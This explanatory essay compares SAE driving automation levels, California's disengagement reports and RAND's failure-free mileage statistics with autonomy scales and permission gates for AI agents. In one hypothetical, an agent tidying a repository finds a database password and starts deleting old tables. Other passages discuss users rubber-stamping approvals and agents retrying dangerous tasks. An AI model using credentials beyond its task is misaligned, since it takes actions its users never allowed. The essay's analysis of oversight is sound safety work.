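# What Driving Automation Levels and Disengagement Data Teach About Giving AI Agents More Autonomy

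## Driving automation levels and permission ladders for AI agents

Driving automation levels classify systems that do some or all of the driving. The usual scale runs from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person could. SAE International, an association of engineers, sets out the full scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016.

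An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Companies that build agents have to decide, as carmakers did earlier, how much the system may do before a person has to check it. Many use a permission ladder, an ordered set of settings that let an agent do progressively more without human approval. At lower settings, the agent shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a single action before the agent takes it. At higher settings, the user can turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time.

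Carmakers moved from driver assistance to driverless service in stages. At each stage, they and their regulators argued from the operating record, which covers what people had observed of the system in real use, including its failures and the human interventions. Developers and users of AI agents now reason in much the same way, concluding that an agent that has behaved well while someone watched it can have more autonomy. The strength of that argument depends partly on what separates one level from the next, and the car scale defines this more precisely than its popular image as a ladder suggests.

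### The six SAE levels

SAE International sorts driving systems by who steers, brakes and accelerates, who watches the road and responds to it, and who takes over when something goes wrong. The scale covers only the real-time work of driving, so it excludes choosing the destination. It also excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts briefly and doesn't change the driver's job.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system fails | Operating conditions |
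|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who must respond when alerted | Limited |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Any in which a typical driver could cope |

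A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature handles both, but the driver has to watch the road with either one. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the driver's role, and SAE International's 2014 summary sheet, *Automated Driving*, identifies it as a key distinction. A Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to everything that happens on a road, so a human has to watch for what it misses. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". On a quiet freeway, Level 2 and Level 3 cars might still feel identical from the driver's seat.

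At Level 3, people may stop supervising, but they must stay ready to take the wheel when the system alerts them or when the car itself plainly fails. If a front tyre bursts, SAE International expects the person in the seat to notice the pull and steer for the shoulder, whether or not an alert sounds. At Level 4, the user no longer has that duty. If a Level 4 freeway feature reaches the end of the freeway while its user is asleep, the car has to bring itself to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, turning on its hazard lights and summoning help.

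These roles describe what the design requires of people, regardless of what they do. A driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still has a duty to take over. A feature's level therefore doesn't show whether people do the job the feature gives them.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's driving automation level according to what the finished product is meant to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. A feature meant for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even if it meets a road it cannot handle, and a prototype meant for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a safety driver, a trained person who takes over when needed, sits behind the wheel. This rule is sensible for classifying designs, but it can mislead people reading safety data, because a person may have been ready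 to brake during "Level 4 miles".

### The operating domain

The operating domain, which J3016 calls the "operational design domain", is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. It can be very small. J3016's examples include a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away by one prescribed route.

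A feature's automation level describes who does what, and is separate from its domain, which describes where and when it operates. SAE International acknowledges that its six levels combine the two into a single scale for simplicity, and it asks anyone describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 to give both. Driverless airport shuttles, for example, have run at Level 4 for decades, but on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower level.

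Level 2 and Level 4 differ in who has to handle failures, so a Level 4 car confined to a few streets is not just a better Level 2 car. A Level 2 feature may work on highways across a whole country, but it relies on a driver to catch what it misses. The Level 4 car meets far less variety, but must handle its own failures because nobody in it has that job. Engineers could improve the Level 2 feature for years, on every road it covers, and still not have a system that can bring itself to a safe stop when it fails.

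Responsibility for keeping a feature within its domain also depends on the level. Features at Levels 3 and 4 must monitor their own limits and prevent anyone from engaging them outside those limits. The standard does not require this of Level 2 features, where the driver judges whether it is appropriate to use the system.

In J3016, SAE International describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they don't imply a ranking by merit or technical sophistication, or an order of deployment. It also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. One car can have a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 parking feature, and use them on the same trip.

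The SAE levels are ordered by how driving is divided between the human and the system, with each higher level giving the system more of the driving or more of the conditions. Nothing in the standard makes success at Level 2 a qualification for Level 4, and a company that wants to argue from one to the other has to bring its own evidence. SAE has not always made this clear. Its 2014 sheet advertised "a step-wise progression through the levels" on one side and said on the other that they imply no particular order of market introduction. The American National Standards Institute's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* describes automation as rising on a gradient from one level to the next, which is right as a description of how the driving is divided.

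### Two scales for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build their scale around the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a design choice separate from the agent's capability and environment. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only call a calculator can have a great deal if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

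Their five levels are five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to tidy a code repository, the shared store of a software project's files and their history. The model, the tools and the repository would be the same at all five levels.

When the programmer is the operator, the agent waits for instructions. The programmer decides what needs tidying and opens a file. The agent may point out that a function looks unused, but it deletes nothing until the programmer agrees.

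As a collaborator, the programmer edits the agent's draft plan, handles the risky library updates and leaves the file renaming to the agent. The two work in parallel, and the programmer can rewrite the agent's changes or take over its share of the work at any time.

A programmer acting as a consultant has less control. The agent now plans and does most of the work, and asks the programmer questions that call for knowledge or taste, such as which naming convention the team prefers or whether anyone still uses the old test folder. The programmer can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly.

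The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. For example, if the programmer specified beforehand that deletions need approval, the agent chooses the files and then asks, "Delete these forty files?" An observer gets no questions. The agent tidies the whole repository, and the programmer can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

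Approver is the least reliable of the five user roles. Feng and colleagues worry that users will lose interest and approve whatever appears, and that an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about. They also describe an agent that can earn revenue only after a user clicks "approve", and judge it about as risky as one that needs no click. If so, the approval step on its own is weak evidence of safety. A log of two hundred approved deletions doesn't show whether the programmer read the lists before approving them.

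Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make an agent's level checkable. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. If any of these changed, for example if the agent gained a tool that can modify a database, the developer would have to renew the certificate, because the change could alter how the agent deals with its user.

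The test they sketch for assigning a level fits less well with the rest of the essay. Evaluators run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add user involvement a step at a time until it reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level. This comes close to measuring capability, which they meant to keep separate from autonomy. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone would be rated low in autonomy because it kept failing, even though its users would have no say in what it did. SAE International avoids this problem by assigning levels based on design intent, but performance then has to be shown by other means.

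In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) base their levels of AI agent autonomy on the driving automation scale. The levels run from A.0, where the system depends entirely on its principal (usually the person or group it acts for), to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. At A.2, the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control at any time, much like a Level 2 driver. At A.3, the system does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it can do everything "in certain circumstances", and the principal keeps oversight for other circumstances.

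A Level 4 car that reaches the edge of its operating domain must get itself to safety, and its passenger has no duty to help. A.4, the agent level borrowed from Level 4, still relies on the principal as a backstop, so in that respect it is closer to Level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Waymo's driverless cars at A.4, noting that the company keeps remote monitoring and that a car may request human assistance. J3016 classifies such cases by what the remote person does. A car can still be Level 4 if a remote worker only assists it, for example by telling the stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag. It is Level 3 if the system sometimes relies on a remote person to take over the driving when it fails.

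Autonomy is also only one of four measures in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme. They rate the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with tools, both at A.3 for autonomy, but they rate Claude higher on the other three measures. One of these, "efficacy", combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. AlphaGo scores E.1 because it can act only within a board game, while Claude scores E.3 because it can operate a computer. The other two measures are goal complexity and generality. A system's profile can change whenever a developer changes the model, the tools or the deployment.

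Neither team treats the highest level of autonomy as the goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its alignment is robust. Feng and colleagues think the risks of an agent that people only observe may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though they make exceptions for closed test environments and for tasks so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

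### What the agent scales lack

The largest gap is the operating domain. No level on either scale requires the agent to detect that it has left the conditions it was built for, or to stop when it has. Feng and colleagues do tie their certificates to an environment, and the efficacy score reflects what kind of environment an agent can affect. In the tidying example, the domain might be one repository with good automated tests, a separate working copy and no access to live systems. If the agent finds a database password in a configuration file and begins to clean up old tables, it has left that domain, but its autonomy level has not changed. Only a restriction that someone built around the agent would prevent this.

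The car scale also specifies who takes over when something goes wrong. Up to Level 2 it is the driver, at Level 3 it is a person who must respond to an alert, and at Levels 4 and 5 it is the system. The agent scales define this duty less clearly. An approver deals with the problems the agent reports, but it is unclear who should catch mistakes the agent hasn't noticed. An observer can shut the agent off, but Feng and colleagues list as an open question what happens after that. A car stopped on the shoulder with its hazard lights on is in a known and fairly safe state, whereas a repository may not work at all if the agent is stopped after renaming half the files, while the other half still refer to the old names.

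Handing a task back to a person is easier in principle for an AI agent than for a car at speed, because the agent can often wait an hour for a decision and the car cannot. This holds only if the agent stops at the right moment and the person reads what it has sent.

### When a record at one level supports the next

People nearly always argue for moving a system up a level by citing its record at the level below. That record is good evidence for the next level only if five conditions hold.

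1. The system is the same. A new model, a new sensor or a new tool can make the old record a description of something else.

2. The tasks and surroundings are alike. Clean miles on freeways reveal little about city streets, and a season of renaming files reveals little about deleting databases.

3. Failures would have been seen. A crash usually announces itself. A wrongly deleted file may go unnoticed until someone needs it, and until then the record looks spotless.

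4. The effect of human supervision can be separated out. Suppose an agent makes 10 harmful errors in every 1,000 tasks and its user catches 95% of them. The record shows one harmful outcome per 2,000 tasks. If the user stops checking and nothing else changes, the rate is twenty times higher. The supervised record could justify the change only if someone had also counted the catches, and had worked out which of them prevented real harm.

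5. There was enough exposure. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 tasks, on average, it still has about a 90% chance of getting through its first 100 without a disaster.

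## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars on public roads to file yearly reports of disengagements, meaning switches from automated to human control. Companies, campaigners and journalists used the counts to argue over how close the cars were to driving with nobody at the wheel. The DMV ended the requirement in April 2026.

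### Who filed and what counted

Every company with a testing permit had to file an annual report by 1 January, covering the year ending 30 November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether the car had a driver, who or what ended automated driving, and a plain-language account of the cause. Companies also listed how many miles each car had driven in automated mode each month, so readers could calculate a disengagement rate.

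The reports left out a lot of driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to include driving on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or any system below SAE Level 3. This excluded every Level 2 feature that customers were using on the same roads. Companies also did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service such as Waymo's. By September 2025 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

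Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a car with a safety driver had a disengagement when it detected a failure in its own technology or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take immediate manual control.

The word "requires" in that rule was ambiguous. Suppose a safety driver sees the car drift towards a cyclist and takes the wheel, believing that safety requires it. The company may later conclude that the car would have corrected itself. The rule didn't make clear whether such a takeover counted.

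When the DMV adopted the definition, it said the wording would stop companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement", a remark Waymo (2016) quoted in its filing. But in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the DMV wrote that the old rule had covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". That doesn't match the text of the old rule, though it may fairly describe what some companies reported.

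Companies interpreted the rule differently. Waymo's test cars switched in and out of automated mode many thousands of times a year, and its drivers took over if they had any doubt about safety. Yet Waymo reported only 124 disengagements for 2016. Harris explains in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo simulated what would have happened without the driver, and reported a takeover only if the car would have done something unsafe.

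Other companies seem to have reported nearly every human intervention. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, describes earlier research on the reports from September 2014 to November 2018. Those reports contained 159,840 disengagements, about 147,000 of them from two companies. Both had labelled every human intervention "operator takeover", so the researchers excluded both companies' reports from the analysis.

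### Google's and Waymo's counts

Google's first report covered October 2014 to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles. Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit, published the breakdown. In 272 cases, the car detected a failure, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading, and handed control to the driver. In the other 69, the driver took over for safety reasons.

Google calculated that in 13 of those 69 cases, the car would have hit something if the driver had done nothing. These 13 are the report's closest equivalent to a count of prevented collisions, although they depend on a simulator's prediction of how the car and everyone around it would have behaved. They occurred once per 32,600 miles, compared with once per 1,244 miles for disengagements of any kind.

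Even if the simulator was right every time, the 13 simulated collisions don't give the collision rate of an empty car. In the 272 technology failures, the car relied on a person to take over, and the count doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Bryant Walker-Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, made a similar point to Harris about Waymo's next report. He wanted to know whether the car could have pulled over by itself, as a Level 4 car must be able to do, instead of disengaging at once.

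For 2016, Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, which it presented as a 75% fall in its disengagement rate. It also reported nine simulated contacts. Nearly all of the fall came from failures that the car itself detected, which dropped from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. Drivers' safety takeovers fell much less, from 0.16 to 0.13. Waymo chose the thresholds at which its cars handed back control and described them as conservative. An outsider could not tell whether the fall came only from more reliable equipment or also from changes to the thresholds.

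In 2017 Waymo had 63 disengagements in 352,544 miles, or one per 5,596 miles. Auto Connected Car News' *2,304 Disengagement DMV Reports Mean California Self-Driving Cars Are not Safe* miscalculates this as one per 5,506 miles and wrongly calls the failure rate slightly worse than the year before. Either figure is better than the 2016 rate of one per 5,128 miles. But the improvement was tiny and could easily be chance, since at its 2016 rate Waymo would have had about 69 disengagements over the same distance.

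| Reporting year | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (Google, 14 months) | 0.804 | 1,244 |
| 2016 (Waymo) | 0.195 | 5,128 |
| 2017 (Waymo) | 0.179 | 5,596 |
| 2019 (Waymo) | 0.076 | 13,219 |

Waymo's system was probably improving, and the figures are consistent with that. They are much weaker evidence of how much it improved, because Waymo's software, the roads it drove on and its reporting decisions could all change from year to year.

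Comparisons between companies were even worse. In 2016 Bosch reported more than 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles, a rate about 7,500 times Waymo's. Walker-Smith thought this suggested that engineers were occasionally taking a car out to collect data for a particular project. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles that year. Nearly all of them came from four cars over one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video.

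For 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile trip with no disengagements, a perfect record by this measure. According to Claims Journal, Apple went from about one mile per disengagement to about 118 in a year, while sharply cutting its test miles. It seems more likely that Apple changed what it tested or counted than that its car improved that much.

### What caused the disengagements

The written explanations might have been more useful than the totals. Khan and colleagues sorted the causes given in the 2022 and 2023 reports, which together listed 14,778 disengagements.

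| Category | Typical problem | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The car misjudged what another road user would do | 24% |
| Planning | It chose a poor path or failed to give way | 21% |
| System | Hardware or software malfunctioned | 17% |
| Perception | The car missed or misread an object, sign or light | 17% |
| Control | It steered, braked or accelerated badly | 11% |
| Localisation | It had its own position or the map wrong | 9% |
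| Outside the driving system | Another driver broke the rules, or something blocked the road | 1% |

Most of these are problems of judgement in traffic. A car whose sensors and computers all work can still predict that a van will wait when the van is about to pull out. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements, some of them out of caution, so the stated cause was often someone's opinion about a mistake the car had only begun to make.

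The shares are not very stable. Planning fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while system problems rose from 11% to 24%. Khan and colleagues attribute such swings partly to companies joining and leaving the programme and partly to changes in what the remaining companies tested and how they described it. Apple filed 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of those for 2023, so the table depends heavily on what one company tested and the words it used.

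Companies also reused the same phrases so often that only about 4% of the reports across the two years contained a distinct description. The law firm Fenwick (2020) noted that Toyota Research Institute had described almost all its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", which could mean practically anything. The DMV had asked for enough detail for a non-technical person to understand the circumstances, but gave companies no fixed categories.

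### Why the count rewarded late intervention

A hypothetical example shows how poorly disengagement counts could measure safety. Two companies run identical software on the same city streets for 100,000 miles each. Each company's cars get into 100 awkward situations, such as edging towards a cyclist. Without human help, the software would recover in 90 of them and hit something in the other 10.

The first company tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt. They step in all 100 times and nobody gets hurt. If the company reports every takeover, its rate is 1 disengagement per 1,000 miles.

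The second company tells its drivers not to take over until a collision is imminent. In 90 of the situations, the car recovers without the driver's help. In the other 10, the drivers take over, but so late that they prevent only nine of the collisions. This company reports 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which makes it look ten times better than its rival, although its software is no better and it has had a crash.

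California required separate collision reports, so a careful reader could have found the crash. But in a smaller test, the second company might by luck have had no crashes, and its record would then have looked better in every respect.

Choosing easier roads has a similar effect. Suppose the cautious company moves 80,000 of its 100,000 miles to quiet freeways, where awkward situations are ten times rarer. It would then meet 20 of them in the city and 8 on the freeway. Its disengagement rate would fall by 72% with no change to its software.

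Waymo's use of simulation could correct for cautious drivers. If a company with cautious drivers replays its 100 takeovers in simulation and reports only the 10 that would have ended in a collision, its count matches that of a rival that reports 10. The count then depends on how accurately the simulator predicts whether a cyclist would have swerved or a van would have stopped. If it wrongly predicts no collision in three of the 10 cases, the company reports seven, and the public has no way to find the other three.

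Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because safety drivers would feel the pressure when making decisions. Fenwick argued that counting disengagements discouraged difficult tests, even safe ones, since a company that ran them would look less ready than its competitors. It also mentioned accusations that some companies had made their miles easier over time to appear to be making progress, but did not name the companies.

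None of this shows that a company told its drivers to wait. Waymo described the opposite policy, writing that its aim in testing was to gather data safely rather than to minimise disengagements. But readers could not have used the published totals to tell a company that followed such a policy from one that didn't. Counts of how often users interrupt an AI agent have the same weakness.

### The argument over the reports

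Waymo's public view of the reports changed. *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017), published just after the company's disengagement rate had fallen by three quarters, cited the new disengagement report as "one indication" of progress. When the 2019 figures came out, Waymo wrote on Twitter that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities and did not distinguish the company from its rivals.

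Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, called it "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal about whether a car is ready for commercial service. He suggested that companies and regulators would learn more from large volumes of raw test video. Waymo and Cruise were right to object to ranking companies by disengagement counts. Bad results don't explain their objection, since both companies had improved that year and Cruise's miles per disengagement had more than doubled.

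The companies' complaint that the figures lacked context was less convincing, since they wrote the descriptions of the disengagements themselves. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

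Consumer advocates wanted to keep the reports and often read them as a simple count of failures. In January 2016, the DMV was proposing to require a licensed driver in every self-driving car, while Google wanted to build cars without steering wheels. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog asked how Google could propose such a car when its technology had failed 272 times and its drivers had felt compelled to step in another 69 times.

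This was a reasonable argument about the cars of 2015, which handed control to a person when something broke. Google itself estimated that the drivers had prevented 13 contacts. A high count could be a good reason to keep the driver in the car. But the figures couldn't show how long a driver would be needed or how low the count would have to fall before the driver could leave, so a low count was a poor reason to take the driver out.

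Simpson's other argument was about disclosure. Companies were also testing in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, which did not require similar reports. "We have no idea what's happening in the other states," Auto Connected Car News quoted him as saying. Uber had given up a trial in San Francisco rather than apply for a California permit, and was testing in Arizona and Pennsylvania instead. Claims Journal called California's figures the "only standardized measure" of the technology available to the American public. That overstated their consistency, because companies counted disengagements differently, but the public had no better figures.

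One possible remedy was to keep counting disengagements but define them more precisely. Pete Kelly, managing director of the research firm LMC Automotive, wanted policymakers to specify when a safety driver should take over and to require fuller accounts of what the car was doing at the time. Khan and colleagues offered their categories as a template for consistent reporting.

### The 2026 replacements

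California first planned to ask for more disengagement data. Its April 2025 draft rules included monthly disengagement reports, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load if New DMV Law Passes*. The industry collectively opposed the expansion, arguing that other measures were more closely connected to safety. The DMV agreed, and its revised draft of December 2025 dropped the reports altogether.

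In February 2026, California's DMV released figures for the year to November 2025 and said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". A spokesman had said much the same about the 2019 figures. By 2026 the count had another problem, because nearly half of the more than 9 million test miles that companies logged in the 2025 reporting year were in cars with no driver who could take over.

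The DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, along with changes to its permit stages and enforcement powers. The agency wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because drivers often disengaged for routine or discretionary reasons. Companies must now report the following instead:

| Measure | What companies report | When it applies |
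|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a safety driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing with a safety driver, and deployment |
| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely | Driverless testing, and deployment |
| Hard braking | Each time the system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least 0.5 seconds and the car loses 3 metres per second or more, on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour | Testing, with or without a safety driver |
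| Distance | Miles driven | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | Crash reports in the federal government's format | Testing and deployment |
| Police notices | Notices that police officers issue when they believe a car has broken a traffic law | Testing and deployment |

The new measures close some of the old gaps. All except the braking reports also apply to commercial service, and companies that are testing must file monthly instead of yearly. The California State Assembly paper notes that, before the change, the DMV had learned of immobilised cars only from social media and news reports.

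The braking measure also leaves much less room for interpretation. A car travelling at 45 miles per hour that brakes at 6 metres per second squared for half a second loses 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour, and the company has to report it. Two companies with the same braking data should get the same count, regardless of their drivers' judgment. The DMV set the threshold high enough to leave out harmless braking, which might otherwise mislead the public. The count still depends on the roads where the cars drive, and a hard stop for a child may be the right response. The measure applies only when the automated system brakes, so it misses cases where the system fails to slow down and the safety driver brakes hard.

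That case would have to be reported as a system failure. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can no longer leave one out because its simulator predicts a harmless ending. But the company first has to decide that a malfunction occurred. If every part of the car is working and the software misjudges a cyclist, one company might call that a malfunction and another might call the takeover a precaution. The definition includes situations where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", which could cover the cyclist error. If companies read it more narrowly, the public will no longer see many of the prediction and planning errors that filled the old reports.

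## RAND's calculation of how many miles prove safety

Deaths are easier to count than disengagements because companies can't argue much about whether one happened. But deaths are so rare per mile that a test fleet could be far more dangerous than human drivers and still not have had one. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known calculation of how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death for that record to be good evidence of safety.

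Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* compares automated cars with human drivers, using US crash figures for 2013 as the human benchmark. That year, 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 without a death, but human drivers would have had about a 99% chance of covering the same distance without one.

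### The failure-free formula

The calculation treats each mile as a separate trial, which the car passes if it has no fatal crash. R is the car's chance of passing one trial.

1. The chance of getting through n miles in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n.

2. Suppose the car is only just as safe as the benchmark. R^n is then its chance of having a clean record anyway.

3. To reach a confidence level C, testers keep driving until that chance has fallen to 1 − C. At 95% confidence, R^n = 0.05.

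4. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For deaths, R is 1 − 0.0000000109. The top of the fraction is about −3 and the bottom is about −0.0000000109, so n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. A confidence level of 50%, which carmakers sometimes use for components, would require 64 million miles, and 99% would require 422 million.

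The 95% confidence level means that a car worse than the benchmark would have less than a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. It is not the probability that a car with such a record is as safe as a human driver.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, and would have none only 5% of the time. A fleet twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore present 275 million miles as a lower bound, and then consider fleets that do have crashes.

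### Measuring a fleet that has crashes

Suppose testers want to estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so with x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, which is 20% when x is 96. At the human death rate, a fleet would have 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars about 400 years to drive.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even longer. If its true death rate is 20% lower, a test at 95% confidence would have a 50% chance of detecting the difference after about 5 billion miles, and an 80% chance after more than 11 billion. Over the longer distance, the fleet would cause about 99 deaths, compared with 124 for human drivers. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance of detection would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

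A fleet needs far fewer miles to measure its injury and crash rates than its death rate, because injuries and crashes happen more often. Reported crashes are about 174 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can record the same number of crashes in about 1/174 of the distance it would need for deaths.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
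|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That the fleet is 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes for this reason. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. His suggestion works if a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to kill as a human driver's, but they might not be. A fleet could have fewer scrapes in car parks and still, very occasionally, fail to detect a pedestrian while driving fast.

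Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, thought RAND's assumed fleet of 100 cars made the problem look artificially hard. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Strigini (2025) replied that the RAND calculation concerns whether to allow mass operation at all. A fleet of 100,000 cars can provide excellent evidence about its own safety, but only after it has been allowed on the road.

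### Clean actions by an AI agent

The formula isn't specific to cars. When failures are rare, ln(R) is almost exactly minus the failure rate, and ln(0.05) is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is therefore about 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 failure-free trials and 5.8% after 50.

Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions without a serious failure. The bound is 3 failures per million actions. If its users then run it for 10 million actions a day, the record is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30 serious failures a day.

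Agents accumulate actions much faster than cars accumulate miles. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take 30 million actions without a failure, or three days of work at that volume. For a widely used agent, it is harder to establish that those actions resemble the ones it will take next.

A single user has far less data. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), a paper from a company that makes a permission gate for agents, examines the rule of thumb that an agent can act unattended after ten clean approvals. After ten clean approvals, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. By the same formula, a user who would tolerate a 10% failure rate when the agent edits documentation should wait for 29 clean approvals. For changes to business logic, a user who would tolerate 2% should wait for 149.

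Their gate resets the count to zero whenever the user rejects an action, which undermines the 95% confidence level. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 10% failure rate would reach 29 clean approvals in a row after 202 actions on average, and an agent with a 20% failure rate after about 3,200. Users who keep counting until they get a clean run will eventually promote almost any agent. The confidence level holds only for a single test whose length is fixed beforehand.

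*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another rule, from a practitioner's article, which gives an agent more autonomy over a type of action once users approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. Nobody had measured whether 95% was the right threshold. The reliability of that percentage also depends on the number of proposals. If a user approved 19 out of 20, the true rejection rate could be as high as 22%, but with 1,900 approvals out of 2,000, the upper bound would be about 6%.

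### What counts as one trial

An agent's actions vary far more in the damage they can do than miles vary in difficulty. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of agents running on its Claude models, found that only 0.8% of actions on the company's public API appeared to be irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

At that share, a million actions include 8,000 irreversible ones. If only these can do serious harm, the useful bound is 3/8,000, or about one failure per 2,700 irreversible actions. While the agent's mix of work stays the same, it makes no difference whether we count all actions or only irreversible ones, and 10 million actions a day could still include up to 30 failures. But if the agent moves to a job where a fifth of its actions are irreversible, the same clean record is consistent with up to 750 serious failures a day at the same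 volume.

Counting single actions also exaggerates how much evidence a long task provides. Suppose each task takes 100 actions, and a misunderstanding at the start makes all of them harmful. A million harmless actions are then only 10,000 separate trials, so the upper bound is 3 harmful tasks in 10,000. At 10 million actions a day, that means up to 30 harmful tasks a day, containing 3,000 harmful actions.

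Sessions are a poor substitute, because one user may finish five tasks in a session while another spreads a single task over a week. The task is probably the best default unit, with a separate count for each kind of action that could do serious harm. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent system for scientific computing whose permissions also depend on the kind of action. The agent can read files and edit the user's own workflow folders without approval, but it needs approval for every job it submits. Its developers would want evidence about a specific kind of action, such as resubmitting a repaired job, before letting the agent do it unattended.

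Even a well-chosen unit can mislead if an agent can try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. A clean record in these tests means that the agent failed every time. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. For a four-step task with ten failed attempts at each step, the limit is 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

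### Testing the assumptions on agents

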